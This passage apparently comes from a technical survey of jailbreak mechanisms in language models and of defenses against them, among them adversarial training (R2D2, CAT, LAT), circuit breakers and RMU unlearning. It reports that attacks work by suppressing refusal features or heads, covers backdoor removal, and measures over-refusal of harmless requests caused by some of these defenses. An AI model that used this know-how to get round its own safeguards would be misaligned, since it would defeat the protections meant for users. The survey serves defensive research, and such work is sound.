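Yeo and colleagues repeated the search for seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category's list, while others appeared in only some. Suppressing the shared features produced more harmful answers than suppressing the features specific to a category, even on requests from that category. They interpret the category-specific features as representing particular harms and the shared ones as controlling refusal.

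The harm features influence the refusal features. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for suppressing randomly chosen features. It also made the models much less likely to begin a refusal. This resembles the two-stage arrangement in Haiku and fits Zhao and colleagues' observation that harmfulness directions vary more between categories than refusal directions do.

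If many kinds of harm lead to the same few refusal features, an attack can succeed either by hiding the harm or by suppressing refusal directly. Yeo and colleagues report that adversarial jailbreaks suppress specific refusal features. But their search began with features close to the refusal direction, so it would tend to miss any representation of harm that points in a different direction. The harm and refusal directions overlap little in Llama 2, so the search may have missed a good deal.

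*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* studies the same question in attention heads. Its experiments used pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbroken version. Of roughly 10,000 attacks, only 378 on Llama 2 7B and 176 on Llama 3 8B met this condition. For each head, the paper measured how much the distribution of contributions to refusal on plain harmful requests overlapped with the distribution under attack:

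overlap = ∫ min(p₁(s), p₂(s)) ds

Overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for completely separate ones. Among the heads that distinguished harmful from harmless requests and had an overlap below 0.5, the paper found 20 in Llama 2 and 21 in Llama 3 whose contributions fell under attack, mainly in early layers. Contributions rose in another 19 heads in Llama 2 and 17 in Llama 3, mainly in middle layers.

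As the previous section described, suppressing the early heads is enough to make the models comply. Suppressing all of them raised attack success to 83.7% on Llama 2 and 99.5% on Llama 3, while suppressing the same number of random heads as a control raised it to only 10.2% and 4.0%.

The meaning of the surviving signal is less certain. The words of the original request contributed about equally to both groups of heads, but the text added by the attack lowered the activity of the early heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised that of the middle heads by about the same amount. The middle heads may therefore be responding to suspicious wording in the jailbreak as well as to the harm in the request. The paper also identifies them by their contribution to the refusal direction, so their activity does not directly measure harmfulness in Zhao and colleagues' sense.

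The signal also weakened. In Llama 2, the average strength of activations in the middle and later layers fell from 0.397 on plain harmful requests to 0.222 under attack. It fell further, to 0.181, when the researchers suppressed the middle heads.

The study pools GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. With so few successful pairs, the attacks that succeeded most often could dominate the averages, so a signal that appears in the pooled data might be missing from one of the attacks.

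### Which attacks hide the harm

Kwon's probe results make prefilling the clearest case of a model recognising harm without acting on it. Persuasion, which surrounds a request with arguments for answering it, is probably similar. Zhao and colleagues classified prompts by their position relative to the harmfulness clusters and detected 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. Most of these requests therefore still looked harmful inside Qwen2, even though it answered them.

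PAIR and AutoDAN prompts also seem to remain recognizable as harmful in the model's activations, at least in Llama 2 7B. Probes used by He and colleagues classified these prompts as safe in the early layers but as harmful by the final ones. In one AutoDAN example, the refusal head was active while the model wrote the start of a refusal, but its activity dropped as the model began to help. Measuring only before the first word of the response would miss this change.

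Some attacks that dictate a format may belong here too. Requests for a Wikipedia article succeeded 67% of the time on Vicuna, yet the model's state often stayed close to the harmfulness vector. Ball and colleagues saw the same with one of the JSON attacks. They suggest that the model may not have learned to refuse in such formats, or that its training to follow instructions outweighed the harm.

In most cases, a GCG suffix probably leaves the model's representation of harm intact and prevents the model from acting on it, but the evidence is weaker than for prefilling. The suffix does not change the request's activations, but its effect on refusal varies between models. In one GCG example on Llama 2, the most likely next words included both words for refusing and words for complying, with the complying ones more likely.

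The acronym jailbreak hides the harm from Haiku, at least until the model writes the dangerous word. DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon may do the same, since the probes in *JailbreakLens* classified their prompts as safe at every layer of Llama 2 7B. Personas and fictional settings also moved Vicuna's activations away from the harmfulness vector. Except in Haiku's case, the measurements could instead reflect a loss of refusal. Testing the prompts against a harmfulness direction taken from the instruction's last token would help distinguish hidden harm from lost refusal.

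Disguising a harmful request can also make an attack less effective. Replacing letters with symbols or removing the vowels moved Vicuna's internal state furthest from harmfulness, but these attacks succeeded only about 17 to 19% of the time. Ball and colleagues found examples in which the model apparently did not understand the request. A disguised request works only if the model can recover enough of its meaning to answer, and by then the model may also represent its harm. Training a model to refuse whenever it represents harm could therefore help against some disguised requests, as well as persuasion and prefilling, but not against requests whose harm the model never represents.

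## Adversarial training on prompts and on activations

A developer can train a model to withstand jailbreaks without knowing whether the jailbreaks hide the harm in a request or block the refusal. Adversarial training, which alternates between attacking a model and training it to withstand the attacks, is older than chat models. Researchers have adapted it to jailbreaks by using attacks that search for changes to the prompt's tokens, to the vectors that represent those tokens, or to the activations in later layers.

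### A search inside a training loop

Adversarial training nests one optimization problem inside another. The inner problem is to find the change δ to an input x that makes the model's loss as large as possible, within some size limit ε. The outer problem is to adjust the model's weights θ so that even this worst loss is small:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ, with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε, of L(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

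Here yᵢ is the correct output for xᵢ, and L measures how far the model is from producing it. For an image classifier, x is a picture, δ is a slight change to its pixels, and y is the correct label. Without the limit, the search could turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog, and no classifier could be expected to answer "cat".

Researchers solve both problems only approximately, usually using projected gradient descent for the inner one. Each step moves δ a little in the direction that helps the attack most, and if δ is then longer than ε, the algorithm shortens it to length ε. If ε is 1, for example, the algorithm shortens (1.2, 0.9), which has length 1.5, to (0.8, 0.6). After several steps, the developer updates the weights with the perturbation in place, and the search begins again on the updated model. The model therefore learns to resist only the attacks that the search can find.

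The inner problem is harder for language models for two reasons. Tokens are discrete, so an algorithm can't change one by a tiny amount and follow the gradient. The attacker also needs a particular kind of failure. Any wrong label is a failure for a classifier, but a perturbation that turns a refusal into gibberish is not a jailbreak. Most of the methods below therefore give the inner search a target, such as a specific harmful answer, and try to make it more probable.

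### Training on GCG suffixes

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, used GCG as the inner search. They called their method Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2. GCG needs about 20 minutes to produce one suffix for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 GPU, so starting a new search for every training example would take far too long. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts throughout training. At each iteration it draws eight of them, improves each with five GCG steps against the current weights, and then updates the weights to reduce the sum of three losses:

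away = −log[1 − p(harmful target | attacked prompt)]

toward = −log p(refusal | attacked prompt)

utility = −log p(good answer | ordinary prompt)

The away loss is about 2.3 when the model gives the harmful target a probability of 90%, and about 0.1 at 10%. The toward loss trains the model to give a fixed refusal instead. The utility loss uses UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, to preserve the model's general performance. To keep the suffixes varied, the procedure resets a fifth of the pool every 50 updates. The full run of 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100s.

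Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral 7B. GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B. The improvement was smaller for attacks that do not resemble GCG, including PAIR, TAP and a search over few-shot examples. Mazeika and colleagues suggested that general robustness might require training on several different attacks. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, the model scored 6.0, against 6.5 for Mistral's own chat version.

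That modest loss understated how often the model refused harmless requests. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) wrote 40 harmless requests as blunt commands, the style of the harmful requests in the training data. The R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of them. It refused to tell a story when ordered to but agreed when asked politely, and polite phrasing could also get it to comply with a harmful request. The model had apparently learned, in part, to refuse blunt commands whatever their content. Knowledge tests such as MMLU had not revealed this because researchers usually run them without the chat template, and the model refused much less without it.

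### Perturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues proposed continuous adversarial training (CAT), which avoids the search over tokens. A model begins by converting each token v into an embedding E(v), the vector that starts its residual stream. CAT adds a small vector to every embedding in the prompt:

E(v₁) + δ₁, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ, with each ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The perturbed embeddings generally match no real token, so nobody could type them as a prompt, but the search can follow the gradient directly. It takes ten steps toward a specified harmful answer, and the limit on the perturbation's size is between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average embedding's size. Training then updates the model's weights using much the same three losses as R2D2. A variant called CAPO replaces these losses with a preference-optimization loss that keeps the model close to its original behavior, so it needs no ordinary conversations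 as training data.

An attack for R2D2 takes 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes, while an attack for CAT takes 10 of each, about 128 times fewer in total. Xhonneux and colleagues report a reduction by a factor of at least 299 over a whole training run.

They tested the models on 40 harmful requests. For Gemma 2B, CAT lowered the success rate of GCG from 70% to 5% and of PAIR from 27.5% to 15%. For Mistral 7B, it lowered GCG's rate from 87.5% to 17.5%, but PAIR's only from 90% to 77.5%. CAPO cut PAIR's rate on Mistral to 7.5%, but the model then refused about a third of the harmless commands. CAT also caused over-refusal in Phi-3-mini, so the problem is not unique to R2D2.

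Gemma became no more robust when Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned it with the CAPO loss but no attack, so the perturbations were necessary. It is less obvious why resistance to perturbed embeddings should extend to text. A GCG suffix leaves the activations on the preceding request unchanged and works through the tokens that follow, whereas CAT alters the request itself. Training with CAT still protects against GCG, so a defense doesn't have to reproduce the mechanism of the attack it stops.

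An outside comparison was less favorable to CAT. *MixAT* (2025) combines embedding perturbations with prompts that a language model has reworded to be persuasive. Three of the attacks in its tests each succeeded at least 40% of the time against a version of Zephyr 7B trained with CAT, but never against the version trained on this combination. This supports Mazeika and colleagues' suggestion that a model needs training on several kinds of attack, even when one of them is continuous.

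### Perturbing a hidden layer

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the perturbation further into the model. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide the model at some layer into a first part f, which turns the input into activations, and a second part g, which turns the activations into an output. The objective is

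min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ, with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε, of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

The latent adversarial training objective differs from the standard one only in where the perturbation δ enters. This version is untargeted because the search for δ makes the desired output less likely without aiming at any particular bad one. Casper and colleagues wanted the model to cope with inputs that its developers had not foreseen, rather than to stop an attacker who can edit activations.

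To test this, they planted trojans (also called backdoors), hidden triggers that cause a chosen wrong output. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data with latent perturbations, with perturbed inputs or embeddings, or with random noise in the activations. LAT succeeded most clearly on an image classifier, which they tested on 18 types of attack not used in training. For any given accuracy on clean images, the most robust version was one trained with LAT.

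To apply latent adversarial training (LAT) to Llama 2 7B, the researchers perturbed the residual stream at layer 4 of 32. They clipped the perturbed activations to the range found in the current batch to reduce the risk of pushing the model into meaningless states. LAT removed trojans better than embedding perturbations when the clean data came from one dataset, but worse when it came from another. In some runs, training on clean data made a trojan more entrenched, regardless of the kind of perturbation used. LAT was also sensitive to the choice of layer, and the researchers found no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation. They did not test it on jailbreaks.

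### Aiming at a harmful answer

Four months later, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the inner search a target and tested the result on jailbreaks. Each training example contains a harmful request x, a refusal c and a harmful answer r. The search looks for the perturbation that minimises

L_attack = −log P(r | x, δ) − log[1 − P(c | x, δ)]

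The weights then change to minimise the same expression with the two answers exchanged:

L_defense = −log P(c | x, δ) − log[1 − P(r | x, δ)]

The first loss makes the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely, and the second does the opposite with the perturbation still in place. For the jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 at once. They found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one. Each layer had its own limit on the perturbation's L2 norm (Euclidean length). They perturbed only the prompt's token positions, because the search for a perturbation and the weight update use different answers.

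To protect the model's usefulness, they also trained it on UltraChat with no perturbation. For Llama 2, they used ordinary fine-tuning on the conversations. For Llama 3, they penalized the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's predictions and the original's, which generally worked better. A later reimplementation, in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), runs 16 steps of projected gradient descent, with the perturbation's norm limited to 6.0, and then updates the weights four times. It trains for 500 steps.

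Sheshadri and colleagues compared several ways of training Llama 2 7B. Their baseline, refusal training, used the toward and away losses without an attack. The table shows the percentage success rates of six attacks, averaged over three training runs for each trained model. AutoPrompt is an older gradient-guided search. The many-shot attack also used GCG. Compute is the number of passes through the model relative to refusal training, which is set to 1.

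| Training | Direct request | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 0.0 | 17.7 | 27.7 | 8.2 | 16.8 | 20.8 | 0 |
| Refusal training | 2.2 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 11.1 | 21.0 | 10.2 | 1 |
| R2D2 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 6,558 |
| Embedding perturbations | 0.2 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 9 |
| Embedding and latent perturbations | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 9 |

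Perturbing embeddings and hidden layers together matched or beat R2D2 on every attack except AutoPrompt, with over 700 times fewer passes and about 36 times fewer GPU hours. The model lost little general knowledge, with its MMLU score falling from 46.4 to 45.4, but its MT-Bench score dropped from 63.3 to 58.6 out of 100.

The table gives much weaker evidence that perturbing the hidden layers helps. Embedding perturbations alone account for nearly all of the improvement over refusal training. Adding latent perturbations lowered PAIR's success by half a percentage point and prefilling's by 1.4 points, both within the variation between training runs. The difference for GCG, 1.9% against 0.7%, is clearer but still small. No version had latent perturbations without embedding ones, so the experiment can't show how well latent perturbations work alone.

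For Llama 3 8B, the combined training reduced the success rate of prefilling from 48.8% to 6.8% and of GCG from 19.7% to 0.9%. Refusal training alone reduced these rates to 13.5% and 3.9%. The comparison did not include an embedding-only version. An untargeted version of LAT did about as well as the targeted one on most attacks and damaged general performance less, but was much weaker against prefilling and GCG. This is consistent with the design of those two attacks, which depend on obtaining a particular answer.

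Sheshadri and colleagues graded these responses with StrongREJECT. By that measure, the many-shot attack's success on the original Llama 2 was 20.8%, compared with 94.9% by HarmBench's judge. The trends across training methods were similar under both. The researchers also found prompts by hand that still jailbroke their version of Llama 3.

LAT helped more clearly with backdoors. The team fine-tuned five language models with implanted triggers by preference optimization, using general examples of harmful text without the trigger. This often failed to remove the backdoor without LAT, and adding LAT improved removal for all five. For one backdoor, a reward model that scores harmlessness gave the responses −12.1 before training, −12.7 after training without LAT, and 1.6 after training with it.

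Latent adversarial training (LAT) improved both of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, a task called unlearning. The knowledge was still easy to restore. Training repeatedly on just two examples recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it.

### Where the idea came from

Casper and colleagues trace LAT to a 2018 paper by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues on image classifiers, and cite several later computer vision papers that perturbed hidden layers to save computation or improve accuracy. They also thank Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn for posts written between 2019 and 2022 on worst-case guarantees and adversarial training in latent space. All of this work predates the study of the refusal direction, which appeared three months after Casper and colleagues' own paper.

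They argue for working in activations because there are far too many possible prompts to search, and a model's later layers represent the input more compactly and abstractly. A failure that is hard to provoke with any prompt might therefore be easy to provoke by changing the activations. Some of the resulting states could never arise from a real input, but the researchers count this as an advantage, because the wider search may include failures that testers would miss.

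This argument is incomplete because a real jailbreak may move the activations further than the perturbation limit ε allows, or in a direction that the search doesn't cover. Training on a larger set of states guarantees robustness only if the set contains the states that real attacks produce and the search finds the worst of them. Neither paper shows that these conditions hold, so the case for LAT depends on its test results.

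Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence from interpretability research that fine-tuning changes a model superficially and leaves its underlying capabilities intact. They hypothesize that LAT can remove the circuitry behind an unwanted behavior. But the evidence they cite concerns fine-tuning and does not identify what any jailbreak does inside the model. They say their results support the hypothesis but do not confirm it, and they leave analysis of the mechanisms of harmful behavior to future work, citing Arditi and colleagues as an example.

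Neither objective depends on a direction, head or feature discovered through mechanistic analysis. LAT, R2D2 and CAT could have existed in the same form even if nobody had ever explained how a jailbreak works.

### The effect on the refusal direction

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) later examined how LAT changed the way Llama 2 7B represents refusal. They compared the original chat model with two versions trained further, one with perturbed embeddings and one with Casper and colleagues' untargeted LAT at layer 4. They expected latent perturbations to spread refusal over more directions, making it harder to remove.

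For each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, they subtracted one activation from the other at the last token. They then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of these differences. If the strengths of the directions, known as singular values, are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the share of direction k is

share of k = σₖ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

If there were only two directions, with strengths 3 and 1, the first would account for 9/10 of the total. In the original model, the first two directions accounted for 49% and 5%. Embedding perturbations left these shares similar, at 44% and 5%. LAT concentrated the representation, raising the shares to 54% and 20%, so about three-quarters of the difference between harmful and harmless instructions lay in two directions.

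Abbas and colleagues then computed each model's refusal direction as a difference in means and ablated it at every layer while the model responded to 520 harmful requests. With its own direction ablated, the model trained on embedding perturbations still refused 38.1% of the requests, compared with 20.4% for the original model and 16.9% for the LAT model. Ablating the LAT model's direction also reduced refusals the most in the other two models. The LAT model was somewhat more robust than the other two to ablation of their directions.

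Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes a model more resistant to refusal vectors from other models but more vulnerable to its own. They describe the greater resistance as marginal and not definitive. The greater vulnerability is firmly supported only in comparison with training on embedding perturbations. Compared with the original model, LAT may have made no difference to attacks with the model's own vector, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (13.7 to 20.1% for the LAT model and 16.9 to 23.9% for the original).

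The result is still evidence against the idea that LAT removes the mechanism a jailbreak exploits. If LAT had made refusal depend on many separate parts of the model, ablating one direction should have done less damage than before. Embedding perturbations did give some protection against ablation, but they barely changed the spread of the directions. The concentration of refusal alone therefore can't explain how vulnerable a model is.

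The analysis covers only one model and the untargeted form of LAT, which Sheshadri and colleagues found weaker against some jailbreaks. Ablation requires access to the model's activations, so a model can be vulnerable to it and still resist prompt attacks. The study did not test prompt attacks on these versions.

### Too narrow a set of failures

Tests by other researchers confirm that targeted LAT protects against attacks it was not trained on. *MixAT* tested the Llama 3 8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. BEAST, a fast search for adversarial text, succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% on the undefended model. The success rate of an attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance fell from 94% to zero.

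*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that when adversarial training searches for attacks that elicit one fixed harmful answer, it keeps producing the same sort of failure, usually plain compliance. Real jailbreaks also make models answer in code, in another language or in character, so a model trained on one kind of failure may not have learned to avoid the others.

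Their inner search therefore has no target answer. It learns a set of directions v₁, …, v_K and adds each in turn to the activations at an early layer. For each direction, it measures the average shift cₖ that this causes at a later layer over a batch of harmful requests. It then adjusts the directions to maximise the nuclear norm of the matrix of shifts, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values:

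maximise ‖C‖\* = σ₁ + σ₂ + …, where C = [c₁, …, c_K]

This quantity is greatest when the shifts are both large and different from one another. Two shifts of length 3 at right angles give a nuclear norm of 6, while two that point the same way give only √18, or about 4.2. An average shift is large only if the direction has a similar effect on many requests, so the search also favors consistent failures. The formula does not measure harm, but the model normally refuses these requests, and Chen and colleagues found that the directions increasingly produced harmful answers as the search went on. Some directions led to answers in other languages, role-play or code.

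The outer update trains the model to refuse under every direction. It also keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the originals while the perturbation is active, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues removed the perturbation for those requests.

Chen and colleagues compared their method with targeted LAT and three other latent methods on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They report average StrongREJECT scores, where lower is safer, not attack success rates. On Qwen2.5, GCG scored 49.9 against the original model, 6.9 after targeted LAT and 1.3 after the new method. The contrast between the new method and the older ones was sharpest on CodeChameleon, which disguises a request as a programming task. On Llama 3, CodeChameleon scored 22.3 against the original model, between 18.7 and 19.2 after each of the four older methods, including refusal-feature adversarial training, and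 8.3 after the new method.

Chen and colleagues argue that the older methods failed against CodeChameleon because they never exposed the model to code-like failures. Another possible reason is that probes on Llama 2 classified CodeChameleon's prompts as safe at every layer, while latent training usually starts from plain requests that the model can recognise as harmful. But Chen and colleagues' training also started from plain requests, so this cannot be the whole explanation, and their account fits the results better.

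An experiment on Qwen2.5 suggests that the variety of perturbations matters more than their number, at least on this model. With everything else held constant, training against a single targeted direction gave more protection than training with no perturbation, but less than training against all 512 learned directions. Training against only the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as using the full set.

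Targeted LAT also caused far more unnecessary refusals in Chen and colleagues' tests than in Sheshadri and colleagues', where the Llama 3 model trained with it complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues used OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and found that targeted LAT raised Llama 3's refusal rate from 10.0% to 38.4%. Their own method raised it to 19.5%. They trained the targeted LAT model themselves, so its settings may differ from Sheshadri and colleagues', but the harder prompts probably explain much of the gap between the two papers' results. On Mistral, targeted LAT raised the refusal rate only from 1.2% to 4.7%, and Chen and colleagues' method raised it nearly as much, to 4.2%.

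## Representation rerouting and where it came from

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed a defense that, unlike adversarial training, does not need attacks to train against. They reasoned that attackers can vary their prompts endlessly, but every successful prompt must produce activations that the model uses to write harmful text. If training makes those activations useless for that purpose, the choice of prompt should matter much less.

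They call the general idea a circuit breaker and the specific method representation rerouting. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Short Circuiting*. "Circuit breaker" and "short circuiting" both refer to electrical circuits, not to the circuits of heads and features that interpretability researchers trace.

### How the training works

The method uses two sets of text. The first contains harmful requests and answers written by an uncensored language model. The researchers discarded examples that closely resembled requests in HarmBench, their main test. The second contains text on which the model should behave as before, including UltraChat conversations and XSTest, a collection for measuring exaggerated refusals.

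Llama 3 8B already refused most harmful requests, and the researchers wanted to keep that behavior. They therefore included harmful answers without the requests, so that the model would process the harmful text without first preparing to refuse, and added examples of refusals to the set to be preserved.

Training starts with two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference, while the other receives low-rank adapters, which are pairs of thin matrices whose product is added to an existing weight matrix. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 131,000 numbers to train, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix.

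Both copies read the same text, and the training compares their activations at layers 10 and 20. If h is the frozen copy's activation and h′ is the new copy's, the loss on harmful text is

L_reroute = ReLU(cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = h · h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose the original activation is (1, 0) and the new one is (0.6, 0.8). Both have length one, so their cosine similarity is 0.6, and the loss is also 0.6. If training rotates the new activation to (0, 1), at right angles to the original, the loss is zero. Rotating it further, to (−0.6, 0.8), doesn't reduce the loss any more, because the similarity is −0.6 and ReLU turns that into zero.

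On the text to be preserved, the loss is the distance between the two activations:

L_retain = ‖h − h′‖

Here the same move from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) would cost about 0.89. The full loss is a weighted sum of the two, and the weights change as training proceeds. In the paper's pseudocode, at step t of T,

L = (αt/2T) L_reroute + α(1 − t/2T) L_retain

For Llama 3, α was 10 and T was 150, so the weight on rerouting would rise from 0 to 5 while the weight on preservation fell from 10 to 5. The appendix describes the opposite schedule, with most of the weight on rerouting at first and more on preservation later. Whichever schedule was used, training took only 20 minutes on one A100 GPU. R2D2, the adversarial training on GCG suffixes, took almost 400 times as many GPU hours.

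When an attacker pushes a rerouted model into a harmful answer, the model typically writes a little of it and then lapses into nonsense. Rerouting does not train it to refuse. Zou and colleagues looked for the internal change by prefilling a harmful answer and comparing the activations of the original and rerouted versions of Llama 3. The similarity dropped sharply from layer 10 onward while the model was still reading the prefilled text. In a test on Mistral 7B with the key word lightly disguised, the change came only after the model had started writing. The activation vectors also often grew much longer, although the loss does not require this. The researchers suggest that a developer could train a probe to detect the change, then stop the answer and show a proper message.

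### Results in 2024

Zou and colleagues tested the method with ten kinds of input from HarmBench and elsewhere. They graded the answers with HarmBench's classifier and checked its judgments by hand. The table shows attack success rates as percentages. The embedding attack optimizes the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, and the steering attack adds a direction to the model's activations to make it comply. Both require access to the model's internals.

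| Attack | Mistral 7B | R2D2 | Mistral 7B, rerouted | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| TAP (transferred) | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
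| Translation | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Embedding attack | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Steering attack | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

R2D2 did better than rerouting on translated requests and on GCG, the attack R2D2 had trained on, but rerouting did better on everything else, usually by a wide margin. The comparison is imperfect because R2D2 started from the base version of Mistral 7B and rerouting started from a later chat version.

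The method works best against prefilling attacks, which place the model in the middle of a harmful answer, as the training text does. The attacks' success rate on Llama 3 fell from 84.9% to 3.3%, although the training set contained no actual prefilling attacks.

General ability barely changed. Llama 3's MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 to 8.00 and Mistral's from 7.60 to 7.53, both smaller drops than R2D2's. Refusals of harmless requests rose more noticeably. On 500 inoffensive requests from real conversations, Llama 3's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% and Mistral's from 2.0% to 3.4%, compared with 10.6% for R2D2.

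The training also worked outside ordinary chat. Adversarially altered images made a vision-language model comply with 91.0% of harmful requests before rerouting and 14.3% after. On 100 harmful tasks for AI agents, where the attacker forced the model to begin its answer with a function call, compliance fell from 82% to 14%. The team also built Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines rerouting with other ways of controlling activations. Nine of the ten inputs in the table never succeeded against Cygnet, and the tenth, the embedding attack, succeeded 7.9% of the time.

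In ablations on Llama 3, leaving out the examples meant to get past refusal raised average attack success from 2.5% to 5.8%. Leaving out the added refusals lowered attack success to 0.6% but harmed the model's general ability. The researchers also trained separate models on six categories of harm. Each model was most robust in its own category, and training on broad categories gave more protection against other harms than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. Rerouting needs examples of the harms it should prevent, though it may not need examples of attacks.

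### Representation engineering

The idea of training on activations came from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), written by some of the same researchers who developed representation rerouting. The paper contrasts its top-down approach with mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model from the bottom up in terms of neurons and the connections between them. Representation engineering looks for the pattern of activity across a whole layer that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, without analyzing the components that produce it.

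To find such a pattern, the researchers run a model on pairs of inputs that differ mainly in the concept, subtract one activation from the other, and use principal component analysis to find the direction in which the differences vary most. The dot product of that direction with a new activation measures the concept. To control the model, they add the direction, amplify it, or remove it by projection. Arditi and colleagues later used the same projection formula to ablate the refusal direction.

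Adding a vector every time the model runs is awkward, so the 2023 paper also proposed building the change into the weights. It trains low-rank adapters to make the activations match a target:

target = h + αv_contrast + βv_reading

loss = ‖h′ − target‖

Here h and h′ are again the activations of the frozen and trained copies. The vector v_contrast is the difference between the activations produced by two opposing prompts on the same input, such as one asking for honesty and one for dishonesty. The optional v_reading is the direction found by principal component analysis. Representation rerouting keeps the frozen copy, the adapters and the loss on activations, but drops the concept vectors because it only has to move harmful activations away from where they were.

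*Representation Engineering* is still interpretability research, so the line between the two fields is partly a matter of definition. But its methods can show that a direction controls a behavior without identifying which heads or features produce it. The paper also argues that circuits are unlikely to explain neural networks fully, which makes it odd to describe a defense based on the paper as derived from circuit analysis.

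### RMU and the random vector

The more immediate ancestor is a method for unlearning dangerous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge that could help someone make biological, chemical or cyber weapons. They then developed Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) to reduce it. RMU trains on hazardous and ordinary text with the losses

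L_forget = mean of ‖h′ − cu‖² over the tokens of hazardous text

L_retain = mean of ‖h′ − h‖² over the tokens of ordinary text

where u is a random vector of length one that stays fixed throughout training, and c is a number that sets how long the target is. The first loss drives every activation on hazardous text toward the same meaningless point. Later layers then can't make sense of what they receive.

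On Zephyr 7B, RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Overall MMLU accuracy fell by only a point. However, the model also lost most of its ordinary knowledge of virology, and fine-tuning on hazardous text restored a model's cybersecurity knowledge.

Before RMU used a random vector, an initial version called CUT steered activations on hazardous text toward a direction meant to represent a novice in the subject. When Li, Pan and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately, they found that it worked because it made the activations longer, and that a random direction worked just as well.

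Explanations of why RMU works came later. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* argues theoretically that pushing activations toward a random target lowers the model's confidence in each token, which produces wrong or nonsensical answers. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal study of Zephyr, found that RMU mostly floods the residual stream with what it calls junk when the topic is hazardous. Removing the junk direction for each subject restored coherent answers and recovered about 71% of the lost performance on biology and 45% on cybersecurity. Here, mechanistic analysis exposed a weakness in an existing defense.

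Zou and colleagues describe rerouting as an extension of RMU. They tried RMU's loss, but it needed a lot of tuning and failed to converge on Llama 3. A variant whose target was a new random vector with positive entries at each step did converge, but attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time on average, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss. On Mistral, RMU's loss stopped more attacks than the cosine loss (2.8% succeeded, compared with 7.0%) but lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.5 to 7.1. The researchers chose the cosine loss because it balanced safety and usefulness better. They compared the losses by their results and did not investigate how any jailbreak worked.

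### An earlier attempt to break circuits

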